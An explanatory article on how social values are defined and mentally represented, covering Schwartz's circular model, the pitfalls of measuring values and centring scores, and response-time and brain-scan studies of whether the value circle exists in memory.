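# Mental representations of social values and how they shape attitudes and behaviour

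## What is a social value, and how can a mind represent one?

Social values are abstract ideals, such as equality, freedom, security and success, that people treat as guiding principles in their lives. Psychologists also call them human, personal or basic values. They study how the mind represents these ideals, how the ideals relate to one another, and how they affect what people think of a particular policy, group or product and what they then do.

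Two colleagues on a hiring panel may both rank equality among their highest principles and still disagree about a proposal to favour applicants from groups their employer has seldom hired. One might support the proposal because those applicants have had fewer chances and it would help make up for that. The other might oppose it because he thinks treating people as equals means holding them all to one standard. Roccas and Sagiv (2017) note in *Values and Behavior* that people have invoked equality both for and against affirmative action. To explain how the same value can lead people to opposite positions, we need a clearer idea of what a value is and what it means to have one in mind.

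### Two definitions

In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), the American psychologist Milton Rokeach gave one of the field's standard definitions of a value. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's entry *Values* quotes him as defining it as "an enduring belief" that some way of behaving, or some end-state of existence, is preferable to its opposite, for oneself or for society. A value system is a lasting organisation of such beliefs by relative importance. Rokeach's survey therefore has people rank 36 values in two sets, one for ways of behaving and one for end-states. The encyclopedia entry *Values Theory and Research* lists politeness, honesty and obedience among the ways of behaving. Equality is an end-state, and LibreTexts, an open textbook publisher, prints a list that explains it as "brotherhood, equal opportunity for all", which both members of the hiring panel could accept.

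The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory now dominates the field, defined values differently. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) described them as "desirable transsituational goals" that vary in importance and guide a person or group. "Transsituational" means that the same goals apply in different settings, such as work, home and the polling booth. On this account, values motivate action and give people standards for judging and justifying it. People acquire values partly from the groups that raise them and partly from their own experiences.

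Rokeach's view of values as beliefs and Schwartz's view of them as goals are closer than they seem, because Schwartz lists "belief" first among five features of values on which he finds wide agreement. A value is a belief, concerns desirable end-states or conduct, goes beyond specific situations, guides how people choose and evaluate, and is ranked by importance relative to other values. Security and independence have these features, he writes, but thirst and a preference for blue ties do not. Thirst is not a belief, and a preference for blue ties has little to do with how anyone ought to live.

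The ordering matters because people approve of almost every value on the list. Schwartz's questionnaire uses a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) and 3 (important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Roccas and Sagiv report that even power, which ranks last in most societies, averages about 2.4. People mostly disagree about which values should take priority when they conflict.

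### What a value is not

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing. His dislike of the hiring rule is an attitude, whereas his belief in equality is a value. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) gives examples of the objects of attitudes that range from a mosquito that torments someone at night to capitalism. Attitudes can be negative, whereas values are mainly positive, and attitudes matter less than values to people's sense of who they are. Some attitudes express values, but others do not. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Social Values and Norms*, a person may like skiing simply because it is fun.

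Norms are rules about acceptable behaviour in particular circumstances, such as "Ask every candidate the same questions." A norm creates an obligation, whereas a value creates an attraction. Norms also usually have exceptions. For many people, the norm against killing does not apply in war or self-defence. Societies that share a value can have different norms. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, observes that two societies can both value achievement but differ enormously over what to achieve, how, and when it is proper to try.

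Goals are harder to separate from values, since Schwartz defines values as goals and *Social Values and Norms* denies that they are. According to that encyclopedia entry, values are the criteria people use to choose their goals, and some values, such as intelligence, are personal qualities rather than ends of action. Much of this disagreement is about what "goal" means. Schwartz's definition works if the word covers aims that nobody can finish, such as equality, but the entry is right if "goal" has its ordinary meaning of something specific that a person can finish, such as interviewing six people by Friday.

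A need is something a person requires to keep functioning. Needs can conflict with values, as when the panel member who thinks the rule unjust applies it anyway because he cannot afford to lose his salary. But in Schwartz's theory, values also come from needs. People must look after their bodies, coordinate with others, and ensure that their groups survive, and they turn these requirements into ideals they can name and discuss. For example, a baby needs safety without having any view about it, while an adult who values security thinks it is important and can argue for it.

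Finally, values differ from traits, which describe what someone is like. Roccas and Sagiv contrast "I helped her because I'm an agreeable person" with "I think it's important to help". Both statements explain the help, but only the second justifies it. Someone may also be more introverted than they would like to be, but hardly anyone wishes for different values. In two samples, people rated their satisfaction with their own values at an average of about 4.3 on a five-point scale.

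### Values as things in memory

Roccas and Sagiv call values "cognitive representations of basic motivations". A mental representation is information that a mind stores, that stands for something, and that a person can use in thought and action. For example, a person's representation of their kitchen lets them find a cup in the dark, but if it is out of date, they will reach into the wrong cupboard. A representation of equality can't be checked in the same way, because it stands for a state of affairs that may never have existed. Values also carry feeling. Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, describes them as beliefs tied to emotion, which people feel whenever something activates the value.

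A person can represent a value without holding it; for example, an atheist can understand devoutness very well. Schwartz's questionnaire lets people mark a value as opposed to their own values, which they could not do sensibly without knowing what the value is.

Psychologists who study memory often picture it as an associative network. Each concept is a point, linked more or less strongly to concepts that are similar in meaning or that the person has encountered with it. One person might link equality to fairness, voting, women's pay and a childhood quarrel over cake. When something brings a concept to mind, activation, a temporary readiness for use, spreads along its links and weakens as it goes. The network is a model of how one thought leads to another, and it does not imply that a single brain cell stores equality.

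Accessibility is how easily and quickly something in memory comes to mind. It differs between people because daily use makes a concept easier to retrieve, and it differs from one hour to the next because recent use does too. Accessibility is separate from importance, so a panel member may sincerely rate equality above everything else and still read forty applications without thinking of it. Oyserman emphasizes that values people personally endorse do not influence what they do unless something makes those values salient at the time.

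Researchers make use of accessibility through priming, in which they bring an idea to mind with one task and then measure its effect on a later, seemingly unrelated one. Someone who has just read "doctor" will usually recognise "nurse" a little faster than someone who has just read "bread". The claim that a primed value changes how a person treats a stranger goes much further, and the idea of spreading activation is not enough to establish it.

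Most concepts also have members, and some are more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Paul Hanel, Katia Vione and colleagues, in their chapter of Roccas and Sagiv's book, explain that a member can be typical because it is close to the category's average, because it is close to the ideal, or because the person meets it often. Context can change which members are most typical. A horse is a better example of an animal than a cow if one is thinking about riding, but a worse one if one is thinking about milking. Categories also tend to have blurred boundaries, but members differ in typicality even when the boundaries are sharp. For instance, people treat some odd numbers as better examples than others.

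Hanel, Vione and colleagues think of values as categories of this kind, in which ideals are especially important. The members of each category are instantiations, meaning concrete cases to which someone thinks the abstract value applies. The word can also mean the act of applying the value to such a case. Equal treatment of women and men at work is a typical instantiation of equality, much as a robin is a typical bird. Equal treatment of left-handed and right-handed applicants is a less typical one, as a penguin is among birds, although the principle of equality applies to both cases in the same way.

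### Maio's three levels

In 2010 Gregory Maio, a social psychologist, proposed that people represent values at three levels. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) later took up this scheme in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. The top level is the system, in which values connect with one another. The middle level consists of single abstract values, each with its own importance. The bottom level consists of instantiations, which are the situations, issues and actions that a person links to a value.

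A system-level account has to explain why some values go together and others conflict. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Equality is next to social justice and broad-mindedness, and opposite power and achievement. Someone who values equality should therefore tend to value social justice too, and to care somewhat less about wealth. On the hiring panel, he may value equality as much as she does but value success more, and so think of a job mainly as something an applicant earns. *Human values at the individual level*, a Responsible ICT chapter that draws on Maio's review, also places ambivalence, the use of values in rhetoric, and value change at this level.

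At the level of a single value, such as equality, the representation includes how important the person thinks the value is, what they feel about it, what reasons they could give for it, and how far it belongs to their idea of who they are. These properties are meant to explain why a person can endorse two values but be strongly moved by only one. They are also meant to explain the kind of emotion, which Responsible ICT ties to whether the person treats the value as an ideal or as a duty. Faced with a shortlist of six men, someone who hopes for equality might be disappointed, while someone who feels obliged to bring it about might be uneasy or ashamed.

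Neither of these levels is enough to get a person from the word "equality" to a decision about the shortlist. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009), in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, show how much judgment that step requires. Someone watching two speakers may notice that one is taller and has longer hair, but nobody thinks these inequalities bear on equality as a value. If the audience then applauds one speaker far more than the other, the value might begin to seem relevant. The observer must still decide whether the applause ought to have been equal. One talk may have been more informative, or another value, such as support for the weak, may be a reason to clap harder for the speaker who struggled.

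Maio places this work at the instantiation level, which has to explain how people who share an ideal, and rate it equally highly, can disagree about a case. According to Hanel and colleagues, when people are asked about situations in which equality matters, some think of treating all children alike, others of equal pay and others of ending racism. Hanel, Vione and colleagues give the example of family security, which may bring to mind protection from violence in Brazil and the cost of a good school in Britain. A project description from Cardiff University (2014) suggests that such differences may be a key factor in polarised views about how to apply values.

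Frost (2006) points out in *The Use of Social Values*, a Cardiff doctoral thesis, that a value abstract enough to guide choices almost anywhere is also abstract enough to justify them afterwards. Someone who opposes a hiring rule because a friend would lose the job can still cite equality, and may sincerely believe that equality is the reason. Agreement between a person's values and opinions is therefore weak evidence that the values came first.

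Maio's classification shows where to look for the source of a dispute, but not which level is at work in a given one. If the panel members differ at the system level, he should rate success or some other competing value higher than she does. If they differ over equality itself, they should differ in how they rate it or how strongly they feel about it. If they differ over instantiations, all their ratings could match while the examples they list do not. A survey that collected only importance ratings would then record them as having the same values, and would not show that "equality" makes her think of past discrimination and him of an identical scoresheet.

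## How do a person's values fit together?

Schwartz set out his circular model in full in 1992. He derived its ten types of value from three requirements: the needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, since people who live together have to hold back impulses that might hurt others. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and from the independence people need when dealing with others.

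| Higher-order value | Value | What it aims at | Requirement behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself | Individual, coordination |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Individual |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure | Individual |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | Coordination, group |
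| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Coordination, group |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | All three |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Coordination, group |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Group |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | All three |
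| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Individual, group |

The equality that divides the hiring panel belongs to universalism, and the success that one of its members prizes belongs to achievement.

The premise that groups must survive doesn't imply exactly ten values, and Schwartz did not claim that it did. In 1992 he called his way of dividing values arbitrary, because he thinks they shade into one another as colours do. He cares more about their order. Two values are neighbours if a person can pursue both with the same action, and opposites if pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because someone bent on personal success will often have to pass over people who need help. Tradition conflicts with stimulation because someone who keeps to inherited customs gives up a good deal of novelty.

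Each pair of neighbouring values shares a motive. Self-direction and stimulation both involve an interest in novelty and mastery. Stimulation and hedonism both involve a desire for pleasant excitement, hedonism and achievement both involve a focus on oneself, and achievement and power both involve a desire for social esteem. Power is next to security because controlling people and resources is one way to limit uncertainty. Security, conformity and tradition all preserve order. Conformity and tradition are also close to benevolence because all three tie people to their own group. Benevolence and universalism both involve concern for others. Universalism is next to self-direction, completing the circle, because both involve trusting one's own judgment and being comfortable with difference.

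Two dimensions summarise the conflicts between values, one running between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Hedonism has something of both openness and self-enhancement. Tradition is in the same slice of the circle as conformity but farther from the centre. Schwartz put it there after the first data contradicted an earlier version of the model.

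### Asking people what matters to them

The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 or 57 values, each with a short explanation, such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)" for universalism and "PLEASURE (gratification of desires)" for hedonism. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, on a scale from −1 to 7. Rokeach had people rank values, but Schwartz preferred ratings, partly because people seldom compare every value with every other when deciding what to do.

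The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people without mentioning values, and respondents choose one of six answers to say how much each person is like them. One portrait for self-direction begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." One for power begins, "It is important to him to be rich." Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that he wanted a questionnaire that would work with children from the age of 11, older people, and people whose schooling had not emphasised abstract thinking. On both questionnaires, a person's score for a value is the average of their answers to the items for that value.

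*Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* notes that some people rate almost everything highly and others only a few things. Researchers therefore usually centre the ratings by subtracting each person's mean score from all of their scores. If the two members of the hiring panel fill in the portraits, her ten scores might average 5 and his 3. She scores 5 on achievement and he scores 4, so success seems to matter more to her. After centring, she has 5 − 5 = 0 and he has 4 − 3 = +1, which shows that achievement ranks higher relative to his other values than to hers. Schwartz argues for centring because people act on trade-offs between values, so what matters is how important a value is to them compared with their other values.

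The argument is reasonable, but centring also discards information. She may have a high mean because she tends to tick high numbers, or because she has stronger principles than he does. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found signs of the second explanation in a survey of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. People with higher mean ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (r = .22). The raw self-direction score correlated .23 with that sense of direction, but the centred score correlated only .11. Centring can also make a relationship look stronger. Tradition correlated −.10 with people's ratings of their own health before centring and −.22 after it. The second figure is harder to interpret because a high centred score on tradition implies low scores on other values.

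### From correlations to a map

To see whether values form a circle, researchers use multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that resembles rebuilding a map from a table of distances between towns. A program first correlates every pair of values across all respondents, which makes 1,540 correlations for 56 values. It then places the values as points, treating higher correlations as shorter distances. If power correlates .5 with achievement, .2 with security and 0 with universalism, power's point should be nearest to achievement and farthest from universalism.

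The program then places all the points on a flat surface, measures the distances between them, and compares the order of the distances with the order of the correlations. The two orders won't match at first, so it repeatedly moves the points slightly and measures again until it can't reduce the errors any further. The remaining error is called stress. It is usually calculated by dividing the summed squared errors by the summed squared distances and taking the square root, and zero means a perfect fit. The finished map has no natural top or bottom, so a researcher can rotate or flip it.

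The map shows only points, so the researcher has to draw the boundaries of the ten value types. In general, Schwartz accepted a region if at least 70 per cent of the values inside it were ones he had judged beforehand to express that type. The lines between regions may bend, which gives a researcher who knows where the regions should be some freedom to find them. A proposed type can still fail, however. Schwartz considered spirituality as an eleventh type, with items such as "meaning in life" and "inner harmony", but dropped it because it formed a region in only 42 per cent of samples.

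Schwartz made a separate map for each of 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 people in all, mostly teachers and students. The conflict between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of the maps, and the conflict between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94. All ten values had separate regions in only 29 per cent of the samples, but in 84 per cent each value had either its own region or one it shared with a neighbour.

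To test the order, Schwartz counted how many swaps of neighbouring values it would take to turn each map into the ideal one. Only ten samples needed none. The median was 1.7, and all but one sample needed significantly fewer than a random order would. Samples from Europe and other Western countries fitted somewhat better than those from East Asia and South America. The two broad conflicts therefore have much better support than the exact order of ten values. (A shared structure doesn't mean shared priorities, and how far countries agree on those is a separate matter.)

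The same maps counted against Rokeach's distinction between end-states and ways of behaving. Schwartz's survey kept Rokeach's separate lists, but the two kinds of value did not separate on the maps. Researchers in 19 of the samples added values they thought were missing, and nearly all of these fell into existing regions. Chastity, for example, fell with tradition, and cleverness with achievement. The only new region appeared among Polish teachers, where four of the added values, all to do with good citizenship, grouped together.

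### How much of the circle comes from centring?

Centring changes the correlations between values for purely arithmetical reasons. It makes each person's ten scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value must be offset by lower scores among the other nine. Suppose the ten scores all have the same variance, σ², and their average correlation is r̄. The variance of their sum is then 10σ² + 90r̄σ². Since the sum is zero for everybody, its variance is also zero, and r̄ must be −1/9, or about −0.11. Ten columns of random numbers would give the same average after centring. A modest negative correlation between centred power and centred universalism is therefore poor evidence that anyone feels a conflict between them.

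But centring can't produce the arrangement. If it were the only influence, all 45 pairs of values would correlate at about −0.11, and ten points that are all equally far apart can't fit on a flat surface, let alone form a circle. Besides, this kind of scaling uses only the order of the correlations, so lowering them all by the same amount would leave the map unchanged.

The better test is to leave the scores uncentred, as Schwartz recommends for this kind of scaling. Borg and Bardi tried both kinds of scores in six samples, which included British students, American adults, Iranian students and the large European survey. The average correlation between uncentred values ranged from +.16 to +.39, and the circle still appeared in every sample, so centring doesn't create it. The free two-dimensional maps fitted slightly better without centring, with stress between .038 and .096 compared with .039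 to .139. Centring makes the circle rounder, but it helped only when Borg and Bardi forced the points onto a perfect circle.

The meaning of "opposite" changes when ratings are not centred. In the European survey, 98 per cent of the correlations between uncentred values were above zero, and the lowest was −.04. So someone who rates one value highly is, at worst, about as likely as anyone else to rate the opposite value highly. A habit of agreeing with everything may have raised these correlations, in which case the real conflict is stronger than it appears in the raw ratings. We cannot tell from ratings alone how much of a person's high mean comes from habit and how much from conviction.

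Borg and Bardi also used unfolding, which places people and values in the same space and puts each person closest to the values they rate highest. With raw ratings, this took three dimensions. The values formed a circle on an almost flat plane, and people with higher mean ratings were closer to that plane. This suggests amending Schwartz's picture to show that people differ in how strongly they endorse values in general, as well as in which part of the circle they favour.

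### Predicting other things from the circle

If values form a circle, anything that is related to one of them should be related to the rest in a predictable order. Schwartz (1996), in *Value Priorities and Behavior*, expected the correlations to fall steadily in both directions around the circle, from the value with the most positive correlation to the value with the least positive one. Laid out in a row, they should rise and fall like a wave. In its ideal form the wave is

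r = a + b cos(θ − θ₀)

where θ is a value's angle on the circle, θ₀ is the angle at which the correlation peaks, b is the height of the wave above its midline, and a is the midline. With centred scores of equal variance, the ten correlations have to average zero, so a should be close to zero too. Some negative correlations are then inevitable once there are positive ones, and only their order is informative.

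Age comes close to the ideal. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz reports the correlations between age and all ten values for about 35,000 people in 20 countries. They range from .33 for tradition and .32 for conformity down to −.33 for hedonism and −.37 for stimulation, and they average less than .01. If tradition and conformity share one of nine equal slices of the value circle, the best-fitting wave peaks close to that slice, has a height of about .34, and accounts for more than nine-tenths of the variation among the ten correlations. The wave fits benevolence worst, predicting a correlation of about .27 when the actual one is .13.

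Attitudes to another group are a harder test. Sagiv and Schwartz (1995), in *Value Priorities and Readiness for Out-Group Social Contact*, studied how willing Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs were to have contact with each other. They asked 151 Jewish schoolteachers about seven kinds of contact with Israeli Arabs, from occasional superficial meetings to having their children play together. They expected universalism to correlate most positively with willingness for contact, since it involves accepting people who are different, and tradition to correlate most negatively, since contact exposes people to other customs. They expected power, achievement and hedonism to be largely unrelated to it.

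As predicted, readiness for contact correlated .40 with universalism, .32 with self-direction and −.41 with tradition, and its correlations with power, achievement and hedonism were close to zero. The seven values that Sagiv and Schwartz thought relevant explained 39 per cent of the variation in readiness.

The cosine equation fits poorly here, however. If the wave peaks at universalism with a height of .40, the equation predicts a correlation of .31 for self-direction, one slice away, which is almost exactly right. But it predicts about +.07 for tradition, two slices away in the other direction, where the actual correlation is −.41. For power, nearly opposite universalism, it predicts −.38, but the actual correlation is almost zero. Moving the peak or the midline doesn't make the curve fit. Schwartz acknowledges that none of his three studies produced a true sine curve and writes that nobody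 should expect one, since any given issue will involve some values much more than others.

The remaining prediction, about order, is weaker but still rules out most possibilities. With universalism at the top and tradition at the bottom, the other eight values could fall in 40,320 orders, only a few dozen of which obey Schwartz's rule. The teachers' correlations followed the rule except for achievement, which was slightly out of place. A match by chance is more likely than those numbers suggest, because neighbouring values correlate with each other and so tend to have similar correlations with anything else.

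The order can also break down. The same research included 111 Muslim Arab teachers, for whom readiness for contact with Jews correlated positively with both benevolence and achievement, although these values are on opposite sides of the circle. Sagiv and Schwartz had predicted this because Israel had no separate Arab economy or Arab university, so an Arab citizen who wanted to succeed had to do so among Jews. Their explanation is persuasive because they offered it in advance. If researchers explained every broken order by local circumstances after seeing the data, the circle would no longer predict anything.

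### Nineteen values

If values are continuous, ten is only one way to divide them. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided them into 19. They split self-direction into thought and action, power into dominance and resources, security into personal and societal, conformity into obeying rules and not upsetting people, and benevolence into caring and dependability. They split universalism into concern for everyone's welfare, protecting nature, and tolerance. Humility, previously part of tradition, became a separate value, as did face, the wish to keep up one's public image and avoid humiliation.

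They tested the scheme on 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries, using a new version of the portraits with three items for each value. These were convenience samples, and nearly two-thirds of the participants were students. The first statistical model fell short on one of the usual measures of fit, so the researchers dropped nine of the 57 items and moved another to a different value. The revised model's fit was acceptable in the nine samples that answered on a six-point scale and slightly worse in the six that used an eleven-point scale, where 13 per cent of the answers were missing. Because the researchers chose these changes using the same data, some of the improvement was to be expected. On the maps, which used uncentred answers, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own regions in 80 per cent of the samples, and the four higher-order values were distinct in all 15.

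Dividing a broad value into narrower ones sometimes shows that its parts follow different patterns. Among Italian participants, older people cared more about nature (r = .26) and less about tolerance (r = −.13) than younger people did, though both fall under universalism in the broader division. The gain in prediction can be small. Across all the samples, the broad values explained 14.3 per cent of the variation in agreement that it is hard to get ahead without lots of money, and the narrower ones explained 16.5 per cent.

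The most awkward result for the theory was that universalism and benevolence had largely changed places in all 15 samples. Universalism should be next to self-direction, and benevolence next to the conservation values. In three of the samples, however, tolerance stayed beside self-direction. Universalism and benevolence had also at least partly changed places in 58 per cent of 112 earlier samples that used the 40-item portraits, but not in studies before 2000 that used the Schwartz Value Survey. Schwartz and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation. They suggest that protecting the environment has become a social norm and a matter of safety, which would draw it towards conformity and security. They also note that their new benevolence items dropped conventional virtues such as honesty and forgiveness and described a more voluntary kind of care.

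The second suggestion implies that a value's position depends partly on which items researchers use to measure it. Humility and the wish not to upset people had no stable order either. Tradition again lay towards the outside of the circle in 12 of the 15 samples, but this time beyond societal security instead of conformity.

### Other ways to arrange values

One alternative to a circle is a tree, with narrow values as twigs, broader ones as branches, and four higher-order values as limbs. *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) tested this structure on the 3,261 people from the 2012 study who had used the six-point scale. The tree fitted the data passably. One index of fit, the CFI, was .884, below the .90 researchers usually want, and another, the RMSEA, was .055, within the usual limit of .06.

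To get that far, though, Cieciuch and colleagues had to let some values belong to two limbs. They had planned this for humility, face and hedonism, but they also had to link achievement to openness and conformity to self-transcendence. Each of these extra links joins neighbours on the circle, as one would expect if values are continuous and the tree is a convenient way of dividing them. This doesn't independently confirm the circle, because the analysis used the same answers from the same people as in 2012.

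The Brazilian psychologist Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory is a more distinct rival, which the chapter *Psychology and Value* discusses alongside the theories of Rokeach and Schwartz. Gouveia sorts values by two functions, guiding people towards goals (personal, social, or central goals that serve both) and expressing needs (to survive or to thrive). This produces a grid of six groups rather than Schwartz's circle of ten. Most values fit plausibly into either scheme, so showing that people distinguish excitement from tradition, for example, would not decide between them. A useful comparison would test which scheme better reproduces the correlations between values in the same new sample, with both sides specifying beforehand where each value belongs.

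Neither result would show how values are organised in a single mind, because almost all this evidence consists of correlations across people. A correlation between power and achievement means that people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. It doesn't show that thinking of power brings achievement to mind for any of them, so some psychologists have turned to response times and sorting tasks.

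## Is the circle of values in memory or only in questionnaires?

People's ratings of values could form a circle even if the values aren't organised that way in memory. Suppose the man on the hiring panel fills in the Schwartz Value Survey and gives "successful" a 6. When he reaches "ambitious", he could consult his feelings about ambition, or he could remember the 6 and give a similar number to be consistent. He might then rate "equality" lower because he believes ambitious people care less about it. If thousands of people share that belief, their ratings will form a circle whether or not the belief is true of them.

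Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007) raise this objection and a semantic one in *Basic human values: Inter-value structure in memory*. People might consult their motives only for the first few values and work out the rest from what the words mean, giving near-synonyms similar ratings and near-opposites different ones. The circle would then show how the words are related in meaning.

Research on other surveys gives some support to the idea that the circle is only in questionnaires. *Measuring the menu, not the food* (2024), a review of studies that predict survey answers from the wording of the questions, gives the example of two statements, "The lawn is wet" and "It is raining". People's ratings of the two will correlate, but anyone who understands the sentences could predict that without a survey. A program given only the English text of a widely used leadership questionnaire predicted 80 to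 90 per cent of the pattern in Norwegians' answers to the Norwegian version. A person's first four or five answers were enough to predict the next 40 fairly precisely.

### Timing the second answer

Pakizeh and colleagues measured response times, which people are much less likely to adjust than ratings. In their first experiment, 44 psychology students at Cardiff University spent five minutes reading 48 values and their definitions. A computer then showed them pairs of values, one value after the other. They rated each from 0 (not important to me) to 3 (extremely important to me), and the computer recorded how long they took over the second. Between pairs they counted backwards for ten seconds, for example in threes from 87, to stop one pair from interfering with the next. Everyone saw the same 20 pairs, including these:

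| Pair | Steps apart among the ten values | Angle on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Authority, wealth | 0 | 7.5° |
| Enjoying life, a varied life | 1 | 18.5° |
| Obedient, helpful | 2 | 41° |
| Having fun, clean | 3 | 120.5° |
| Equality, national security | 4 | 103° |
| Forgiving, pleasure | 4 | 174° |
| Ambitious, loyal | 5 | 128.5° |
| Honest, intelligent | 5 | 170.5° |

If the circle describes links in memory, rating one value should activate the values most closely linked to it, so that people judge them faster. Values that share a motive should be linked, and so should opposed values, since someone deciding how much ambition matters has reason to think of the loyalty they might sacrifice for it. Values about a quarter of the circle apart have neither kind of link. Response times should therefore rise and then fall as the distance between one value and the next one rated increases.

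The students' times followed this pattern. The curve was statistically significant (t(753) = −2.49, p < .02), and there was no significant upward or downward trend. The effect was small, as average times on the fitted curve all fell between about 1.45 and 1.7 seconds.

A wish to look consistent seems unlikely to make someone hesitate slightly longer over moderately distant values than over opposed ones. A conscious belief about how values relate could still play a part, because believing that ambition and loyalty conflict links them in memory. So the response times are evidence of a link, but they don't show whether it comes from felt motives or from a belief about them.

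In the second experiment, 52 students saw both values in a pair at once and pressed a key to show which was more important to them. With both values on the screen, the circular model predicts that response times depend on how much the values differ in importance, and no longer on whether one brings the other to mind. People tend to find neighbouring values about equally important, which makes it hard to choose between them, while opposed values usually differ more. Response times should therefore fall steadily as distance around the circle increases, and they did (t(987) = −9.01, p < .001), with no significant curve.

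This second result is much stronger statistically, but it is weaker evidence against the semantic objection. If people rated near-synonyms alike purely because of their meaning, they would also find it hard to choose between them. The result mainly shows that opposed values are not always quick to judge for the same reason, since the same pairs produced a curve in one task and a straight line in the other.

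In the third experiment, another 48 students did the rating task, with one pair removed, and then rated how related in meaning the two values in each pair were, from 0 to 3. Students gave their second answers faster when the pair seemed more related, as research on memory for words would predict. When Pakizeh and colleagues put relatedness and distance on the circle into the same analysis, both predicted the speed of the second answer. The coefficient for the curve was −103 without relatedness and −95 with it (t(811) = −4.12, p < .001), so perceived meaning accounted for very little of the curve.

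However, the students' relatedness ratings may have missed some of the verbal associations between values. "Hot" and "cold" are closely associated words, but people asked whether two values are "related in meaning" could reasonably give a pair of opposites a 0. If students did that for "ambitious" and "loyal", a purely verbal association between them would remain in the data and look like a conflict between motives. A single rating on a four-point scale is also a rough measure of association, so adjusting for it removes only part of the association's influence.

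### The trouble with twenty fixed pairs

Samples of 44, 52 and 48 students are small, but the fixed set of pairs is a more serious weakness. Each value appeared in only one pair, so the effect of its distance from its partner cannot be separated from the effect of the words themselves. Only two pairs had values five steps apart, and their words were "honest", "intelligent", "ambitious" and "loyal", short, familiar virtues that most students could probably rate quickly after any other value. Pairs in the middle of the range included "moderate", "devout" and "social recognition", which may take more thought. Half the students saw each pair in reverse order, but that only averages the speeds of the two words.

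The analysis allowed for some students answering more slowly than others, but not for some pairs taking longer to answer. It therefore treated about 800 answers as separate evidence about distance, although there were only 20 pairs to generalise from. This makes t(753) = −2.49 weaker evidence than it appears. The third experiment doesn't solve the problem, because it gave new students the same words, which would reproduce any effect of the words. However, it measured distance as an angle, which changed which pairs counted as most opposed, and still found the curve, which is somewhat reassuring.

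Students answered slightly faster when their two ratings were closer together (r = .10 in the first experiment and .12 in the third), perhaps because it is easier to press the same key twice. This could explain the quick answers to neighbouring values, but not those to opposed values, whose ratings were, if anything, slightly further apart.

Pakizeh and colleagues acknowledge another limit. The students had just read dozens of values, so the experiments don't show whether one value would activate another in someone who wasn't already thinking about values in general.

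A better design draws the pairs at random. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2014) did this in *Social values as arguments*, using statements such as "Obedience promotes Success". They gave each of 50 British students 20 statements made from a set of 24 values, and no two students had the same pairings. Their analysis allowed for differences between pairs as well as between people. Students agreed more with statements that linked values closer together on the circle. Even after allowing for distance, agreement varied about three and a half times as much between pairs as between people. Response times may behave differently, but this suggests that a fixed set of 20 pairs could be very misleading.

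In an earlier experiment, Maio and colleagues tested whether any strong link in memory between two values makes an argument joining them more persuasive. If it did, arguments joining opposed values should have been more persuasive than arguments joining unrelated ones, but they weren't. On a ten-point scale, 60 students gave an average of 6.48 to arguments joining similar values, 6.02 to those joining unrelated values and 5.75 to those joining opposed values. The last two averages did not differ significantly. So if opposed values are closely linked in memory, people don't treat the link as a reason to think that one promotes the other.

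The result was weaker in India, where 100 students all rated the same 20 statements. Closeness on the circle had no reliable overall effect there and made a difference only among students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking. None of these experiments rules out the semantic objection that a statement such as "Creativity increases curiosity" may sound plausible simply because the two words mean similar things.

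### Choosing between values in a scanner

The choosing task has a closer replication. In *Neural evidence of motivational conflict between social values* (Leszkowicz, Linden and colleagues, 2017), 23 people in a brain scanner chose the more important value in each of 60 pairs. The researchers drew the values at random from selected parts of the circle and matched the length of the phrases. People took an average of 2.15 seconds to choose between neighbouring values and 1.96 seconds to choose between opposed ones (t(22) = 3.68, p = .001). The result of the earlier choosing task is therefore unlikely to have come from peculiar pairs. The replication doesn't change the evidence from the rating task, which is the one that bears on links in memory.

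The usable scans, from 22 participants, showed more activity during choices between neighbouring values in several regions that earlier research had linked to mental conflict. These included the supplementary motor area, which helps people select one response over another, and parts of the prefrontal cortex. "Conflict" here means difficulty in choosing, so it was greatest for the pairs that Schwartz calls compatible.

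Harder choices take longer, and longer thinking can itself increase activity in these regions. Leszkowicz and colleagues did not adjust for response time, because it was linked to conflict in their task, and they acknowledge that they could not separate difficulty from conflict. They argue that the task involved more than a simple comparison, like judging which of two numbers is larger, because they found no difference in a region that such comparisons usually involve. But the study had only 22 participants, so finding no difference is weak evidence. They also expected a difference in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many theories treat as the brain's main detector of conflict, but did not find one.

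The scans therefore add little to the response times. Cardiff University describes the aim of the research programme as testing whether the brain's organisation reflects the circle. That would require measuring brain activity for values from all around the circle and checking whether neighbouring values produce similar patterns. *Neural coding of human values is underpinned by brain areas*, a follow-up by Leszkowicz, Maio and colleagues, contrasts self-transcendence with self-enhancement values. A difference between those two groups would fit any theory that distinguishes helping others from helping oneself.

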